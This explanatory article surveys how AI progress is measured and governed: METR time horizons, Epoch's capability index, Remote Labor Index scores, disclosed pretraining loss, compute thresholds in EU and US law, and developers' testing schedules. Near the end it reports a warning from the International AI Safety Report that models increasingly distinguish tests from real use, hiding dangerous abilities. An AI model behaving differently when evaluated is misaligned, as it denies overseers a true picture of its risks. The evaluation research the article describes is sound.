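METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of task they can complete. People with relevant expertise first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

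success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 0.86, for example, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds on 80% of tasks that take people about 5.4 hours. The hours are human working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

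Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. The older rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year and the newer one by 10, so a planner who relied on the older trend would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of three after a year. METR describes the older trend as smooth, but it still got steeper. Some of the smoothness comes from averaging over many tasks, as it does with benchmark scores.

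### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

Most of the tasks METR originally used to measure time horizons took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model passes nearly all of them, they can't measure how much longer its horizon is. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart.

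Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this seemed much too conservative, but November's 27 hours is close to her forecast. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

For many long tasks, METR has to guess how long a person would need, because timing people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. In a reanalysis that allows for errors in these guesses, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of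 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current rate.

METR has also added tasks without a checkable answer, and models do worse on them. For instance, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are also much shorter in ordinary work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured on its own. The software trend may therefore be a poor guide to dangerous abilities that depend on judgement or messy practical work.

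### One number for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a × (C − d)))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. The scale is arbitrary and is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

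The latest record is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the recent trend but is only one data point. That trend already includes one change of pace, in which the best score began to rise faster but did not jump. It grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change came roughly when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

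The record can also hide a change at a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts, finds that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A single score can also hide differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering at release.

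### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on a single demanding test can rise much faster than the index. One such test, the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In results that Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

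Two readings 13 months apart aren't enough to tell a jump from a steady climb. Anthropic's results also include two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21%. So the rise had at least one intermediate stage, but the best score then nearly doubled with a single release.

Epoch AI's formula gives a rough idea of how surprising that doubling was. Suppose the best agent of October 2025 had a capability of 150, the value for GPT-5, a leading model at the time. A curve through 2.5% at 150 and 21% at 169 has a steepness of 0.123 and predicts 33% at 174. By this new calculation, a smooth curve accounts for about 12 of the last 20 percentage points. The other 8 could be a real departure from the curve, or they could come from differences in how the testers ran the agents or from the assumed value of 150.

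A forecaster in October 2025 couldn't have made this prediction, because a single score of 2.5% isn't enough to estimate how steep the curve is. Scores on other tests have risen even faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

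### What outsiders can learn from loss

Frontier developers rarely disclose pre-training loss, so outsiders have had little chance to use it as a measure of scale. But in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models (models before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

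The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The perplexities are their exponentials.

| OpenAI base model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

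These values are far below the perplexities of 12 or more in the 2022 study of outlier features, partly because OpenAI used a fixed sample from its own codebase, and code is more predictable than web text. The sample is private, so outsiders can't test other companies' models on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that tokenizers and training data differ between developers, and that OpenAI's own figures may not correct for its change of tokenizer after GPT-4.

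Even within one company, loss has been a poor guide to progress. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the gains in between came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning happens after the base model's loss is measured, and written reasoning lets a model use many tokens on a problem without making it better at predicting existing text.

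*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without chain-of-thought reasoning. It estimates a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and horizons measured this way have doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's software tasks, so dividing one horizon by the other would be meaningless, but the slower growth compared with METR's horizon suggests that much recent progress depends on reasoning at length.

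In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The capability indices show no matching break, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

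The break may reflect OpenAI's schedule more than the pace of research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of improvements at once. Outsiders would need to know the training compute and other details to check this. Even evaluators with company access can't always publish what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

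### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute instead. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOPs.

Laws with compute thresholds use scale as a proxy for a model's ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that these laws largely assume that more advanced abilities come from more pre-training, even as companies turn to reasoning. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither California nor the EU counts the compute a finished model uses to answer users.

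Better methods also make models below a fixed compute threshold more capable. For example, Zhang and colleagues estimated a rise in mathematics scores for models with 13 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly an eighth of the EU threshold.

Compute thresholds are practical because developers can estimate compute before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test of ability. Compute only has to be a rough guide to which developers must assess their models, and the EU can also designate models below the threshold. Compute would be a much worse basis for deciding that a model is safe.

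### When developers test

Developers' first safety frameworks scheduled tests for dangerous abilities by scale and time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

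The calendar limits matter because models can improve without more pre-training. Anthropic's 2024 revision extended the time between tests to six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. In six months, the time horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every 7 months, and 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

OpenAI's 2025 framework ties testing mainly to planned deployments. Testing at release is convenient because the finished model is available, but a company may use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's loss chart already includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2.

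Pachocki now proposes common limits on loss and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor models to a set standard. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the pace since February 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace. Yang (2026), in a Chinese news report on the proposal, writes that no tests yet exist for the abilities OpenAI expects at that level. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit could give developers time to look for new dangers, but they would still have to work out what to test for.

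### How much margin is enough?

Smooth trends allow developers to plan with a safety margin. If progress might be up to three times as fast as before, they can test three times as often, or act well before a model reaches a danger level. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives some basis for this range, reporting that METR's assessment of Anthropic found abilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's 2023 policy included such a margin, intended to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger.

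But a margin in general capability gives different amounts of warning for different abilities. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test of some dangerous skill, and the next release gains 5 points on Epoch AI's index, as Claude Fable 5.2 did. The formula for the index then gives these scores:

| Steepness of the test (a) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12, as estimated for the Remote Labor Index | 5% | 9% |
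| 0.3 | 5% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 51% |

All three curves are smooth, but on the steepest one the ability goes from rare to common in a single release. Developers can't measure how steep a curve is until scores start to rise. Looking for rare successes or fine-tuning a model on the task might give an earlier signal, although neither method has worked reliably far in advance.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that biology tests would catch a step change in advance. Evaluators can correctly rate a model below a threshold without knowing how far below it is, or how much of that gap the next model will close.

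The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review commissioned by governments, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's trend in software tasks as a key reference for that report, but the trend can't reveal an ability that a model doesn't show when tested.

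The report also describes a precaution that doesn't require a forecast. Several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This approach applies safeguards unless developers can show that the ability is absent, so it may restrict some models that lack it.
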